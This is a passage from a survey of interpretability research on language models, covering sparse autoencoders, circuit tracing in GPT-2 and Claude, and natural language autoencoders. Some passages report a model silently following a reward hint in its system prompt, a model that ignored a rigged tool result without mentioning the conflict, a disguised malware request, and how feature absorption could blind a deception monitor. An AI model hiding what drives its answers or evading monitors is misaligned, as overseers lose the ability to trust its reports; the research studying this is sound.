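Later researchers used Olah's phrase for the whole reconstruction error and began to examine what is in it. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) tried to predict the error $x - \hat{x}$ of autoencoders for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 from the activation $x$, using only a linear formula. The formula predicted between 15 and 72 per cent of the variation in the error, which should not have been possible if the error were random noise. A similar formula predicted between 70 and 95 per cent of the variation in the error's size. The autoencoders therefore seem to miss whole groups of directions. Large autoencoders also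 did badly on mostly the same tokens as small ones.

The part that the linear formula could not predict, by contrast, stayed about the same size in the middle layers as the list of features grew, provided the number of active features stayed fixed. When Engels and colleagues trained new autoencoders on this part alone, they got worse reconstructions and less readable features than from the linear part. Even so, leaving this part out damaged the model's predictions in proportion to the part's size.

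Some of what sparse autoencoders leave unexplained looks like ordinary features that a better autoencoder could learn. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) supports this. Its autoencoders, trained only on medical text, left a smaller error on medical text than general-purpose ones did, and less of that error was linearly predictable.

Nobody has identified what the nonlinear part consists of. One suggestion is that some features are not single directions. Shi and colleagues note that some language models represent the days of the week and the months as points on circles, much as the small networks did with numbers in modular addition. An autoencoder can only approximate a circle, using several separate directions, and the label on each direction would give little hint of the circle.

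### The random-network test

A readable list of features might reflect the text more than the language model. To check this, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on Pythia models whose parameters they had replaced with random numbers (*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*). These models had 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and could not predict text.

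For each autoencoder, a language model wrote explanations of 100 randomly chosen features. It then used each explanation to judge whether the tokens marked in a passage were those where the feature had been active. In the largest Pythia model, the scores for the random and trained versions overlapped. Reconstruction scores were often similar too. Heap and colleagues also included a control that used fresh random numbers as the input for every occurrence of a word, so the model could not recognise the word. The explanations in this control did little better than chance.

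The control suggests that random networks score so well because they still preserve information about which word came in, and a feature that is active only on the word "serendipitous" is easy to explain. Features in later layers depended less on a single token in the trained models, but stayed tied to one token or a few in the random ones. The test therefore does not show that autoencoders find only trivial features in trained models, but a high average score does not rule that out.

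A second version of the test keeps the language model but removes much of the autoencoder's learning. Shi and colleagues report that Korznikov and colleagues (2026) froze parts of the autoencoder at their random starting values, or kept its directions close to them. These restricted autoencoders scored 0.87 on automated interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones, and 0.73 on a test that edits facts, compared with 0.72. The remaining parts had still learned from the data, so the comparison mainly shows that these scores depend very little on whether the directions are right.

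Defenders can point to more specific tests that the random versions fail. When GPT-2 had to choose between Mary and John, trained autoencoders allowed much more precise control than one with frozen directions. Karvonen and colleagues (2024) tried to reconstruct chess positions from the features of a model trained on lists of moves. They scored 0.85 out of 1 with the trained model and 0.01 with a random one. Heap and colleagues reply that chess is a special case, since a useful idea such as a fork need not be rare, whereas rare words in language usually have specific meanings. That explains the difference well, but it also means whether the test is informative depends on the task.

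### Autoencoders that disagree

An autoencoder's features can also vary between training runs. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proves that perfect reconstruction does not prevent this, using the simplest case, where all activations lie along a single direction. For an activation of (1, 0, 0), one TopK autoencoder could use two features almost perpendicular to it, (0.1, 0.995, 0) and (0.1, −0.995, 0). With a value of 5 each, the perpendicular parts cancel and the sum is exactly (1, 0, 0). Another autoencoder could do the same with (0.1, 0, 0.995) and (0.1, 0, −0.995). Both have zero error, yet the features of one are almost perpendicular to those of the other.

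Intervening on such features can give misleading results. If a researcher switches off one feature in the first pair, the other pushes the activation about 5 units sideways, to where the model's own activations never go. The original penalty would discourage this arrangement, because the values add up to 10 rather than 1. TopK would not, because it limits how many features are active but not how large their values are.

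In practice, the disagreement between training runs is milder. Shi and colleagues report that Leask and colleagues (2025) trained two small autoencoders from different random starting points, and 94 per cent of the features in one had a close match in the other. Gerasimov and colleagues (2026) found that the features that reappear in new runs carry most of the useful information, while the others mostly respond to rare spellings and other surface details. These unstable features tend to occupy the same region of activation space in every run, even when their individual directions change. A claim about the region may therefore still hold after retraining, even if a claim about a single feature does not.

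Changing the length of the list has a larger effect. In Anthropic's study, one "San Francisco" feature in the smallest autoencoder became two in the middle one and eleven in the largest, which is called feature splitting. The eleven may be finer concepts that Claude uses, but an autoencoder can also split features when no finer concepts exist. Makelov and colleagues (2025) generated artificial data with exactly two features. Shi and colleagues explain that a randomly constructed list of 1,000 features got a lower loss than the best list of two, across a wide range of penalties.

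Absorption is harder to notice because it leaves gaps in features that look correct. Suppose an autoencoder has one feature for words starting with S and another for the word "short", in perpendicular directions of length 1. On "short", both should have a value of 1, for a total penalty of 2. If the "short" feature instead points along the sum of the two directions, it can represent both with a value of 1.41 while the S feature stays at 0, which lowers the penalty without making the reconstruction worse.

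Chanin and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in Gemma 2 2B. A feature for words starting with S activated on most such words but not on "short", where a feature for that particular word activated instead. Switching off the "short" feature greatly reduced the model's preference for the correct first letter, while switching off any other feature had little effect. Average absorption rates reached about 35 per cent in the autoencoders they tested, and were higher in those with longer feature lists and fewer active features. Shi and colleagues caution that these tests cover only first letters. If the same happened to a feature for deception, someone monitoring it could miss a common kind of lie because that kind had its own feature.

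### The dispute over baselines

Researchers had hoped to use features for practical tasks such as detecting topics in a model's activations and steering the model, which means changing its activations to push the output towards a chosen concept. Much simpler methods can do both. A linear probe, which is a formula trained on labelled examples, can detect a concept. To steer the model, a researcher can subtract the average activation on texts without the concept from the average on texts with it and add the difference to the model's activations, or ask for the concept in the prompt.

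Shi and colleagues report that Wu and colleagues (2025) compared autoencoders with prompting, further training, probes and differences of averages, and found the autoencoders uncompetitive at both steering and detection. Kantamneni and colleagues (2025) tested detection under conditions that might favour autoencoders, such as few examples, wrong labels or test data unlike the training data. Autoencoders beat ordinary probes on some datasets but did worse on average in every condition. Adding autoencoder features to the other methods did not consistently improve results.

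The dispute about steering continues, and a later reply to Wu and colleagues is titled *Steering LLMs? Actually, Sparse Autoencoders can outperform simple baselines*. Some earlier evidence also favoured autoencoders. For several concepts, Templeton and colleagues calculated a direction from the same few examples they had used to find the corresponding feature. They could not interpret these directions, most of which failed to steer Claude even where the feature succeeded. Simple methods may therefore need more examples than that comparison used.

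A stronger reply is that probes and differences of averages work only for concepts someone has already thought of, while an autoencoder can find concepts nobody was looking for. OpenAI later used features in this way to explain why versions of GPT-4o had become misaligned. Another defence is that the comparisons with baselines measure usefulness, and features could describe the model correctly but still be poor for steering it. This second defence needs separate evidence that the description is correct, which the common scores do not provide.

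### Improved autoencoders

Several newer designs target particular faults. A Matryoshka autoencoder, named after Russian nesting dolls, has to reconstruct each activation several times, first from a short list of features and then from longer lists that include the short one. General features therefore have to remain useful on their own, so specific features absorb them less easily.

In 2025, Karvonen and colleagues compared more than 200 autoencoders of seven designs on eight measures. Increasing the number of features from about 4,000 to 65,000 worsened absorption in every design except Matryoshka, which also led on five of the eight measures at the larger size. Shi and colleagues point out that the Matryoshka design imposes a hierarchy in advance, so finding a hierarchy in the results does not show that the language model has one. In one of the artificial tests by Korznikov and colleagues,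 Matryoshka recovered only 0.03 per cent of the true directions, while TopK recovered 99.9 per cent.

In 2026, Chanin audited six of the measures using artificial data with known features and advised against using two of them. One of the two ranked a list of true features, with exactly the right values, below 11 of the 35 trained autoencoders. The advantage on absorption does not depend on either measure, so it is still fairly good evidence for the Matryoshka design.

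### From features to computation

A feature can show that a model distinguishes a concept, and steering can show that later layers respond to it. Claude 3 Sonnet has a feature that is active on the names of computer functions that add numbers, including functions that do so only by calling another function. When Templeton and colleagues activated it on code that did something else, Claude treated the code as if it added numbers.

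This is good evidence that Claude represents both what a function does and what it is called. But the feature doesn't show how Claude read the definition, followed the call from one function to the other and concluded that the result was addition, or how later layers turn "this function adds" and the numbers 5 and 3 into 8. An autoencoder reconstructs the activations at one point in the model, and two models could compute the same features there in different ways. OpenAI made the same point when it published the GPT-4 features, calling them only one step towards interpreting the model, because researchers would still have to find out how the model computes and uses them.

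Researchers have since tried to connect features across layers in attribution graphs, which trace how some features contribute to others on a single prompt. Another approach is to divide the parameters themselves. Shi and colleagues describe a 2026 study in which Bushnaq and colleagues divided about 28 million parameters of a small language model into 38,912 simple components, aiming for only a few to matter at any one token. Between 6,500 and 7,000 components stayed in use whether the researchers allowed half as many components or four times as many, so this method seems less prone to splitting. However, when the researchers searched for damaging combinations, they could still change the output drastically by removing only components the method had marked as unimportant.

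## Tracing single computations by changing them

To trace how a model gets from a question to its answer, researchers usually pick one task, work out which parts of the model seem to matter, and test their account by changing activations in the middle of a run.

### How GPT-2 small picks the right name

The sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" should continue with "Mary". In *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), Wang, Variengien and colleagues traced how GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads, gets this right. They measured success by subtracting the wrong name's score from the right name's. The difference averaged 3.56 over 100,000 such sentences. A difference of 3.56 makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one.

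Activation patching can show which parts of the model produce this difference. It takes three runs:

1. Run the model on the original sentence and note the score difference.
2. Run it on a sentence with the same structure but three unrelated names, such as "When Anna and Peter went to the store, Tom gave a drink to", and record the activations.
3. Run the original sentence again, but overwrite one head's activation with the one from the second run. Let the rest of the model continue from there and note the new score difference.

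Suppose the difference falls from 3.5 to 1.5. Since the two sentences differ only in their names, the original answer must have depended on information about the names that came through this head. If the difference stays at 3.5, either the head carries no such information or the rest of the model can produce the same difference without it.

A head can affect the output directly or through later heads. To separate these effects, Wang and colleagues mainly used a refinement called path patching, which replaces what a head sends along one route and leaves its other routes unchanged. They began with the heads that directly change the names' scores, then looked for the heads that influence those, and kept working backwards. The resulting circuit has 26 heads in seven groups.

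| Group of heads | What they do in the example |
|---|---|
| Duplicate-token | At the second "John", attend to the first and signal that the name is a repeat |
| Previous-token | Copy information about the first "John" to the token after it |
| Induction | At the second "John", use that copied information to send the same signal |
| S-inhibition (S for "subject") | At the final "to", steer the name-mover heads away from "John" |
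| Name-mover | At the final "to", attend to "Mary" and raise its score |
| Negative name-mover | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup name-mover | Raise the right name's score if the name-mover heads stop working |

The model finds the names, rules out the repeated one and copies the other. Patching only locates the heads that matter, so Wang and colleagues ran other experiments to find out what each group does. In one, they fed names to the three name-mover heads, and each head put the name it was given among its top five candidates more than 95 per cent of the time, compared with less than 20 per cent for an average head.

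### Three tests of the circuit

To test the circuit as a whole, the researchers switched off heads by replacing their activations with averages over sentences with three unrelated names. These averages keep information about the sentence's grammar but not about who is who. Setting activations to zero gave noisier results, perhaps because later parts of the model rely on the usual average.

The faithfulness test checks whether the circuit can do the task alone. With every other head switched off, the score difference was 87 per cent of the full model's. The circuit was also tested for minimality, meaning whether it needs all of its heads, and each head contributed at least 1 per cent of the original difference under some condition.

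The test of completeness asks whether the circuit includes everything the model uses. If it does, the circuit $C$ and the whole model $M$ should respond alike to the same damage. For any set $K$ of the circuit's heads,

$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$$

should be small, where $F$ is the average score difference and $\setminus K$ means that the heads in $K$ are off. Suppose a model had two separate copies of a method and the researchers had found only one. Their circuit would pass the faithfulness test, but if they switched off that copy, the circuit would fail while the model carried on.

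Wang and colleagues' circuit passed when they switched off random heads or whole groups. But when they searched for the most damaging sets of heads, they found gaps of up to 3.09, almost as large as the model's score difference. Most of these sets mixed heads from several groups and had no obvious interpretation.

When Wang and colleagues switched off all three name-mover heads, the score difference fell by only 5 per cent because the backup heads took over. Someone who looked only at the output would have concluded that the name-mover heads hardly mattered. If changing a part changes the output, the part made a difference in that run, but a part can also be active when changing it leaves the output the same.

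The circuit also leaves out the MLP layers. The model still did the task well when the researchers switched off any single MLP layer except the first, but it could not do the task when they switched off all the later ones together. Wang and colleagues left the role of these layers for future work.

The account also predicted a mistake, which is better evidence that it is right. If the model rules out the repeated name, repeating "Mary" as well should make it choose the wrong name more often. Without an added sentence, the wrong name scored higher in 0.7 per cent of cases. Adding one such as "Mary had a good day" in the middle raised this to 23 per cent, while repeating "John" instead lowered it to 0.4 per cent. Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have found these examples without knowing the circuit, but the intact model made these mistakes, with nothing switched off.

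Researchers still use this task. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports that GPT-2 small got 79.7 per cent of the sentences right. Wang and colleagues had found that the model ranked the right name above the wrong one 99.3 per cent of the time. Different sentences or stricter scoring may explain the gap.

### Attribution graphs

Wang and colleagues explained the attention heads and left out the MLP layers. In *Circuit Tracing*, which Anthropic published in March 2025, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues instead used a method that breaks the MLP layers down into features and takes the attention patterns as given.

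It starts with a cross-layer transcoder. This resembles a sparse autoencoder, but instead of reconstructing activations at one point, it learns to predict what the MLP layers add to the residual stream. Each feature reads the stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP output of that layer and all later ones:

$$a^{\ell} = \mathrm{JumpReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\,x^{\ell}\big), \qquad \hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\,a^{\ell'}.$$

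Here $x^{\ell}$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$, $a^{\ell}$ is the list of feature activations and $\hat{y}^{\ell}$ is the predicted MLP output. JumpReLU sets values below a threshold to zero and leaves the others unchanged.

Replacing the MLP layers with these predictions gives a replacement model. For a small 18-layer test model, the replacement predicted the same next token as the original in about half the test cases, which included only tokens that the original predicted correctly but with less than 80 per cent confidence. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model that Anthropic released in October 2024, the researchers trained a transcoder with 30 million features, of which about 235 were active at each token.

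The replacement's mistakes would build up from layer to layer, so the researchers correct them separately for each prompt. Wherever a prediction differs from the real MLP output, they add the difference back as an error node. They also freeze the attention patterns, so each head puts the same weights on the same tokens as in the original run. These corrections guarantee that the replacement gives exactly the original output on that prompt, so the match is not evidence that the two models use the same method.

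An attribution graph shows how the corrected replacement reaches its output. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error nodes and the candidate next tokens. An edge from feature $s$ to feature $t$ has the strength

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\,w_{s \to t},$$

which is the activation of $s$ times a weight that is fixed for this prompt. With invented numbers, a "Texas" feature with an activation of 2 and a weight of 1.5 adds 3 to the input of a "say Austin" feature. A "say a capital" feature adds 2 and an error node subtracts 0.4, for a total of 4.6. If this is above the threshold, "say Austin" becomes active. Nothing in the graph explains the −0.4, because error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones.

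Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges. A program removes the least influential nodes, typically keeping about a tenth of all the nodes and losing about 20 per cent of the explained behaviour. The researchers then sort similar features into labelled groups by hand. Since the graph describes the replacement model, they treat it as a hypothesis about the original model and test it by raising or lowering the features in the original.

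### Three computations in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied this method to a range of prompts in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, including "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". The model could have worked out the state first or memorised a link between the two cities. The graph contained both a path from Dallas through Texas to Austin and a more direct path that skipped Texas.

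When the researchers suppressed the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" features weakened but the "say a capital" features hardly changed, as the graph predicted. They then replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features taken from the same question asked about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento". A memorised link between Dallas and Austin cannot explain that answer, because the prompt still contained "Dallas". Arora and colleagues found similar steps in groups of Llama neurons.

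In another prompt, the model had to complete a rhyming couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". It wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Although the model predicts one token at a time, features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before it had to produce the rhyme. The "rabbit" features also helped to produce the word "like" in the middle of the line. Suppressing the "rabbit" features made the model write a line that led naturally to "habit" instead.

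The researchers also activated features for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break in 25 other poems, and the new line ended with the chosen word 70 per cent of the time. After a line about moonlight, for example, the model wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green" instead of its original line ending in "night". Such features can therefore direct a whole line, and the "habit" result shows that the model's own "rabbit" features did so in the original couplet. The researchers found features for planned words in only about half the poems they examined, so it is less clear how often the model plans this way. The transcoder may have missed some features, or the model may not always plan. Researchers have since repeated the rhyme experiment on Claude Opus 4.6.

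For 36 + 59, the graph showed several paths working in parallel. One combined a number near 36 with a number near 60 to estimate a sum near 92. Another used only the last digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the sum ends in 5. The number nearest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, the correct answer.

Suppressing the features for a number ending in 6 changed the answer to 98, as if the model had added 9 to 9 in the last place but kept the right tens digit. By the same reasoning, suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 should have given 92, since 6 + 6 is 12, but the model answered 91. Ameisen and colleagues therefore warn against reading too much into the exact numbers. The separation between the paths is clearer, because suppressing the last-digit features left the estimate mostly intact, and suppressing the approximate-size features did not affect the last-digit path.

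The last-digit path includes "lookup table" features, each for one combination of digits. Ameisen and colleagues explain why the model needs some step of this kind. A feature's input from two numbers $a$ and $b$ has the form $u(a) + v(b)$, so

$$[u(1)+v(4)] + [u(2)+v(3)] = [u(1)+v(3)] + [u(2)+v(4)].$$

Suppose each number in an addition contributes separately to a feature's input, and the feature is active whenever the total input is positive. The inputs for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 then add up to the same amount as the inputs for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, because both pairs use the same four contributions. If the feature is active on 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, that amount is positive, so the feature must also be active on at least one of 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, neither of which equals 5. A feature for "the sum is 5" therefore needs an intermediate step.

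When the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, it described the schoolbook method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. The graph for this conversation contained the same features as the graph for the sum alone. Lindsey and colleagues point out that a model learns to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, and learns to add through a different process.

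### Heuristics, spirals and shared neurons

Nikankin and colleagues (2025) describe the arithmetic method differently, as a "bag of heuristics" in which many neurons each respond to a simple pattern, such as a result within a certain range or with a certain remainder after division. Together, these neurons raise the score of the right answer. Ameisen and colleagues found many of the same patterns in their features and also traced how some features feed into others.

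Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) found that models represent numbers as something like a helix, or spiral, which captures both a number's size and its remainders after division by numbers such as 10. They argue that models add by trigonometry, much like small networks trained on modular addition. When they kept only the size and remainder components, the model retained much of its accuracy.

These accounts may describe one computation at different levels of detail. A last digit can be represented as a point on a circle with ten positions, and a feature for "ends in 6" would then mark one part of the circle. In a joint follow-up to the Anthropic papers, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues warn that transcoders can "shatter" such shapes, because they are trained to preserve information but not geometry. So the lookup tables may be partly an artifact of the transcoders. But some important features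 respond to sums that start with particular digits, and Ameisen and colleagues could not describe these in terms of trigonometric waves.

Most of this work used bare sums such as "36+59=". Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, tested whether three Llama 3 models use the same neurons for sums in symbols, Python code and word problems. For each format, they used patching to rank neurons in the later layers at the last token before the answer, then selected those that ranked highly in all three formats. With the earlier layers and attention intact, keeping 100 to 500 of these shared neurons per layer preserved nearly all the performance on addition and subtraction. Switching off only the shared neurons quickly destroyed that performance.

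Naganna and colleagues also found problems that a model got right in one format and wrong in another. Copying the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one corrected over 97 per cent of the failures in addition and subtraction, and 80 to 85 per cent in multiplication. Copying random neurons' activations had almost no effect. They conclude that the failures mostly come from different activations in a shared circuit rather than from different circuits.

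That conclusion goes a little further than the repair experiment supports. The activations at these late layers already contain information about the answer, so copying them may simply supply the right result, even if the failed run went wrong earlier, for example in reading the word problem. The neurons' roles also varied somewhat between formats. On average, only 30.6 per cent of the shared neurons in the largest model received exactly the same labels in all three formats, although the labels overlapped substantially.

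### Counting the characters in a line

In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts when to start a new line in text with a fixed line width. The model receives tokens rather than letters on a page, so it has to count the characters already in the line. Geometry gives a shorter explanation of this line-breaking computation than a list of features does.

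Gurnee and colleagues found that the model represents the count as a position on a curved shape with few dimensions. Each feature covers part of this shape, much as a place cell in an animal's brain fires when the animal is in a particular location. The model adds up the lengths of new tokens as they arrive. Attention heads then "twist" the shape as a step towards the prediction.

Suppose 20 features covered the possible counts and another 20 the possible line widths. A table with a response for every pair would have 400 entries. A geometric account can replace the table with two positions and a rule for comparing them, and it explains why neighbouring features behave alike.

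T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* looked for similar structure in other models. Some sparse autoencoder features responded most strongly at one position in the line and more weakly on either side, but the features' automatically written labels often missed their role in counting. Larger models were not always better at placing line breaks. A partial reproduction, HarmlessAI's *Reproduction of the Anthropic's Counting Manifold* (2026), contradicts one of Anthropic's findings.

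### What the replacement model leaves out

Lindsey and colleagues found that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their published examples are successes, and even those graphs capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

The frozen attention patterns are one major reason. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the model predicts "Sally". The graph shows that "Sally" came from earlier in the text, but not that an attention head picked it out because it followed "Aunt". The Mary and John example would pose a similar problem, because the S-inhibition heads work by changing where other heads attend.

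In other cases, error nodes hide the computation. When Ameisen and colleagues disguised a request for malware with scrambled spelling and capitals, the model refused. Almost all the nodes on the disguised words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace where the refusal came from.

Graphs also omit inactive features, even when their inactivity matters. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, "can't answer" features are active by default, and features for people the model recognises, such as Michael Jordan, suppress them. To explain why the model answers a question about Jordan, a researcher has to know which features were suppressed.

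The replacement model can also respond differently from the original when someone changes it. Ameisen and colleagues made the same changes in both models and compared the effects. The effects were fairly similar one layer later, but the differences grew considerably over further layers, and the size of an effect was harder to predict than its direction. In their case studies, they usually changed whole groups of features and chose the layer where the change had the most effect. Such tests can confirm the broad outline of a mechanism, but not every edge in the graph.

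The labels add another source of error. When Ameisen and colleagues used ordinary text to label addition features, they labelled one "the sum ends in 5" when it actually meant "6 plus 9". They discovered such mistakes by checking every two-digit sum, but nobody can check every instance of a concept like refusal.

Pafla and colleagues doubt that circuits and graphs help people who use a chatbot at work. They describe a clinic that adds up points for test results to decide whether to fast-track a patient. A nurse who changes one result knows exactly how the score will change. An attribution graph doesn't let a chatbot's user predict the effect of a change that reliably, though researchers may still find it useful for debugging.

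### From one prompt to a general method

Other groups have reproduced many of the findings. In Google's small open model Gemma 2 2B, for example, researchers again found a path from Dallas through Texas to Austin, alongside shortcuts. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* announced a public version of the method in May 2025, and people had made more than 7,000 graphs on the website Neuronpedia by the time of the joint follow-up.

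Each of these graphs describes a single run. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues call them "execution traces" rather than general algorithms, because a graph can show how a model adds 57 and 39 but does not directly show how it adds numbers in general. A different prompt may activate other features, or the same features may play another role. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with the word "during", and no single feature was active on all twelve.

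Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* shows how an explanation based on one prompt can be misleading. GPT-2 small should complete "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a number above 11. In 2023, Hanna and colleagues found neurons that raise the scores of later years and lower those of earlier ones, whatever the starting year. Goodfire selected influential features from a graph of the 1711 prompt alone, then tested them on about 100 starting years.

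One of these features raised the scores of large numbers almost regardless of the starting year, so it could raise the score of 62 even when the starting year ended in 90. Another affected the scores only when the starting year ended in a number between 6 and 14. Both could help with 1711, but neither compares two years in general. Goodfire found features relevant to the task, but the account of the computation based on these features differs from the one based on neurons.

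Researchers have to test a mechanism on other prompts to show that it is more general. Lindsey and colleagues found that the feature for adding numbers that end in 6 and 9 was also active in a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, which appeared in 1995, or 1959 plus 36. When they replaced the feature with one for adding two numbers that end in 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. The feature therefore contributes to addition even where the text contains no sum, although they have yet to explain how the model recognises that a citation calls for addition.

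## Translating internal states into words

Readers of an attribution graph or a list of features still depend on labels that a person or another model wrote from examples. Two methods that Anthropic published in 2026 get words from an activation more directly. Natural language autoencoders turn an activation into a few paragraphs, and the Jacobian lens turns it into a ranked list of tokens. The main results for both methods concern Claude models, not the models behind ChatGPT.

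### From an activation to a paragraph and back

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained a pair of language models. The verbaliser receives an activation from the model under study and writes a description of it, up to about 500 tokens long. The reconstructor must recover the activation from this description alone. A sparse autoencoder also reconstructs activations, but from a list of feature values instead of text.

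Both start as copies of the model under study. The verbaliser's prompt asks for a description and contains a placeholder token, and the researchers replace that token's list of numbers with the activation. The reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one the activation came from. Training lowers

$$L = \mathbb{E}_{h}\;\mathbb{E}_{z \sim V(h)}\,\lVert h - R(z)\rVert^2,$$

where $h$ is the activation, $V$ the verbaliser, $z$ a description it writes and $R$ the reconstructor. The reconstructor learns by ordinary gradient descent. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning, which makes descriptions with a small reconstruction error more likely.

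The researchers report the share of variance explained. They divide $L$ by the error from always guessing the average activation, then subtract the result from 1. If guessing the average gave an error of 0.5 and the trained pair had an error of 0.15, the share would be 0.7.

$L$ does not require a description to be true, or even readable. An untrained verbaliser writes nonsense because it has never received an activation from a later layer as an input. In some early runs that began with an untrained verbaliser, the text stayed garbled even while the reconstruction improved. The researchers therefore added a warm start, in which Claude Opus 4.5 read passages cut off at random points and wrote short summaries of what a language model might be considering there. The verbaliser learned to produce these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor learned to produce the activations from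 the summaries. This typically brought the share of variance explained to between 0.3 and 0.4, and reinforcement learning then raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8. A penalty for drifting too far from the starting point also helped to keep the text readable.

### Replies in Russian and an edited rhyme

Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. In one case, the descriptions referred to Russian before the user had mentioned vodka, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". The researchers examined five such conversations, each with a different language. The descriptions repeatedly mentioned the language of the reply long before it began, and hardly ever mentioned other foreign languages.

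Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspected that training had taught the model to guess the user's native language from slight cues. They then found the likely cause in the training data, where some foreign-language prompts had been translated into English but their replies had not. Anyone at Anthropic can inspect the faulty data, so the diagnosis does not depend on trusting the verbaliser.

The researchers also checked descriptions against an attribution graph. Opus 4.6 had to use a calculation tool for a sum whose answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and did not mention the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 before it called the tool, and the graph also showed that features for numbers ending in 91 were active on the original question.

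Editing a description tests whether it reflects something the model uses. The researchers returned to the couplet about the carrot and the rabbit, this time with Opus 4.6. They took the description of the activation at the line break and changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". The reconstructor turned the original and edited descriptions into two activations, and the researchers added the difference between them to the model's own activation. When the added difference was strong enough, "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings.

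The edit worked only about half the time, and some of the new lines were odd, such as one that ended "a mouse in a house of a cat". Replacing the activation outright with the edited reconstruction had no effect on Opus 4.6. Even when the edit worked, the added direction may just have made the word "mouse" more likely, whether or not the model had a plan, because the edited text contains that word.

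A second experiment avoids this problem. The researchers asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number, but a line of code in the system prompt indicated that even numbers earned a reward. The model nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and applied the difference as before, and the model gave odd numbers much more often. The edit contained no number, so it must have acted on a step before the choice of number. However, the behaviour was sensitive to small changes in the prompt and did not appear in the public version of the model.

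### False statements in fluent descriptions

The descriptions contain many false statements. For the carrot couplet, they quoted an introductory line that was not in the prompt. For a passage on Korean historical records, the verbaliser named a chronicle that the passage did not mention. Researchers call such inventions confabulation.

To measure how accurate the descriptions were, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 split them into single statements and check each against the text. For Opus 4.6, about 64 per cent of the statements about a passage's theme were true, compared with 28 per cent of those that named a person or thing and 24 per cent of those about details. False statements were usually still related to the topic. The share of false statements stayed roughly flat during training, even though the reconstructions improved.

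A statement is more likely to be true if it also appears in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens. Deleting a true statement tends to damage the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference varies too much to settle individual cases. These checks all concern the prompt, which anyone can read, and there is no such text to check a statement about what the model suspects or intends against.

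Other researchers later tested how much the descriptions depend on the warm start. They worked with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and altered the summaries that Claude wrote. In one version, every summary ended with a sentence calling for the destruction of Carthage. Reinforcement learning removed the sentence from all the descriptions within the first 100 of its 780 steps. In another, Claude wove a love of Carthage into the summaries themselves. This also almost disappeared, presumably because the words took up space without helping the reconstructor.

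The most revealing version used summaries that Claude had deliberately made false.

| Warm start | Variance explained after training | True statements before reinforcement learning | True statements after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary summaries | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| False summaries | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

The two verbalisers conveyed almost the same amount of information about the activations, but one wrote hardly any true sentences. Training made the descriptions less accurate even with ordinary summaries. A good reconstruction score is therefore not evidence that a description is true.

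One likely explanation is that the reconstructor gets most of its information from the last word of the passage, which Claude usually quoted correctly even when it invented everything else. A verbaliser trained only on the part of each summary about the last token reached 0.67. Another is that the false statements vary with the text in a regular way, and the reconstructor learns to read them as a code.

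Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for hidden codes by rewording descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French. These changes reduced the variance explained only slightly, which is good evidence against a code in the choice or order of words. But a false statement keeps its meaning in French, so this test would not detect a code made of false statements.

Results from Qwen2.5-7B may not carry over to larger models. The Opus 4.6 verbaliser was far more accurate than either of these two, although it explained less of the variance (about 0.61). Relying on a description is riskiest when there is no other evidence, because the verbaliser is a language model and can add its own inferences to what the activation contains.

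### The Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens avoids this danger because it doesn't use a second model to write text. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, July 2026) showed how to calculate the lens from the studied model's own responses to small changes.

Suppose someone slightly increases one number in the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and position $t$. Numbers in the final layer then shift a little, both at that position and at later ones. A Jacobian is the table of all these effects, with one entry for each pair of a changed number and a shifted number. The lens uses the average of many such tables:

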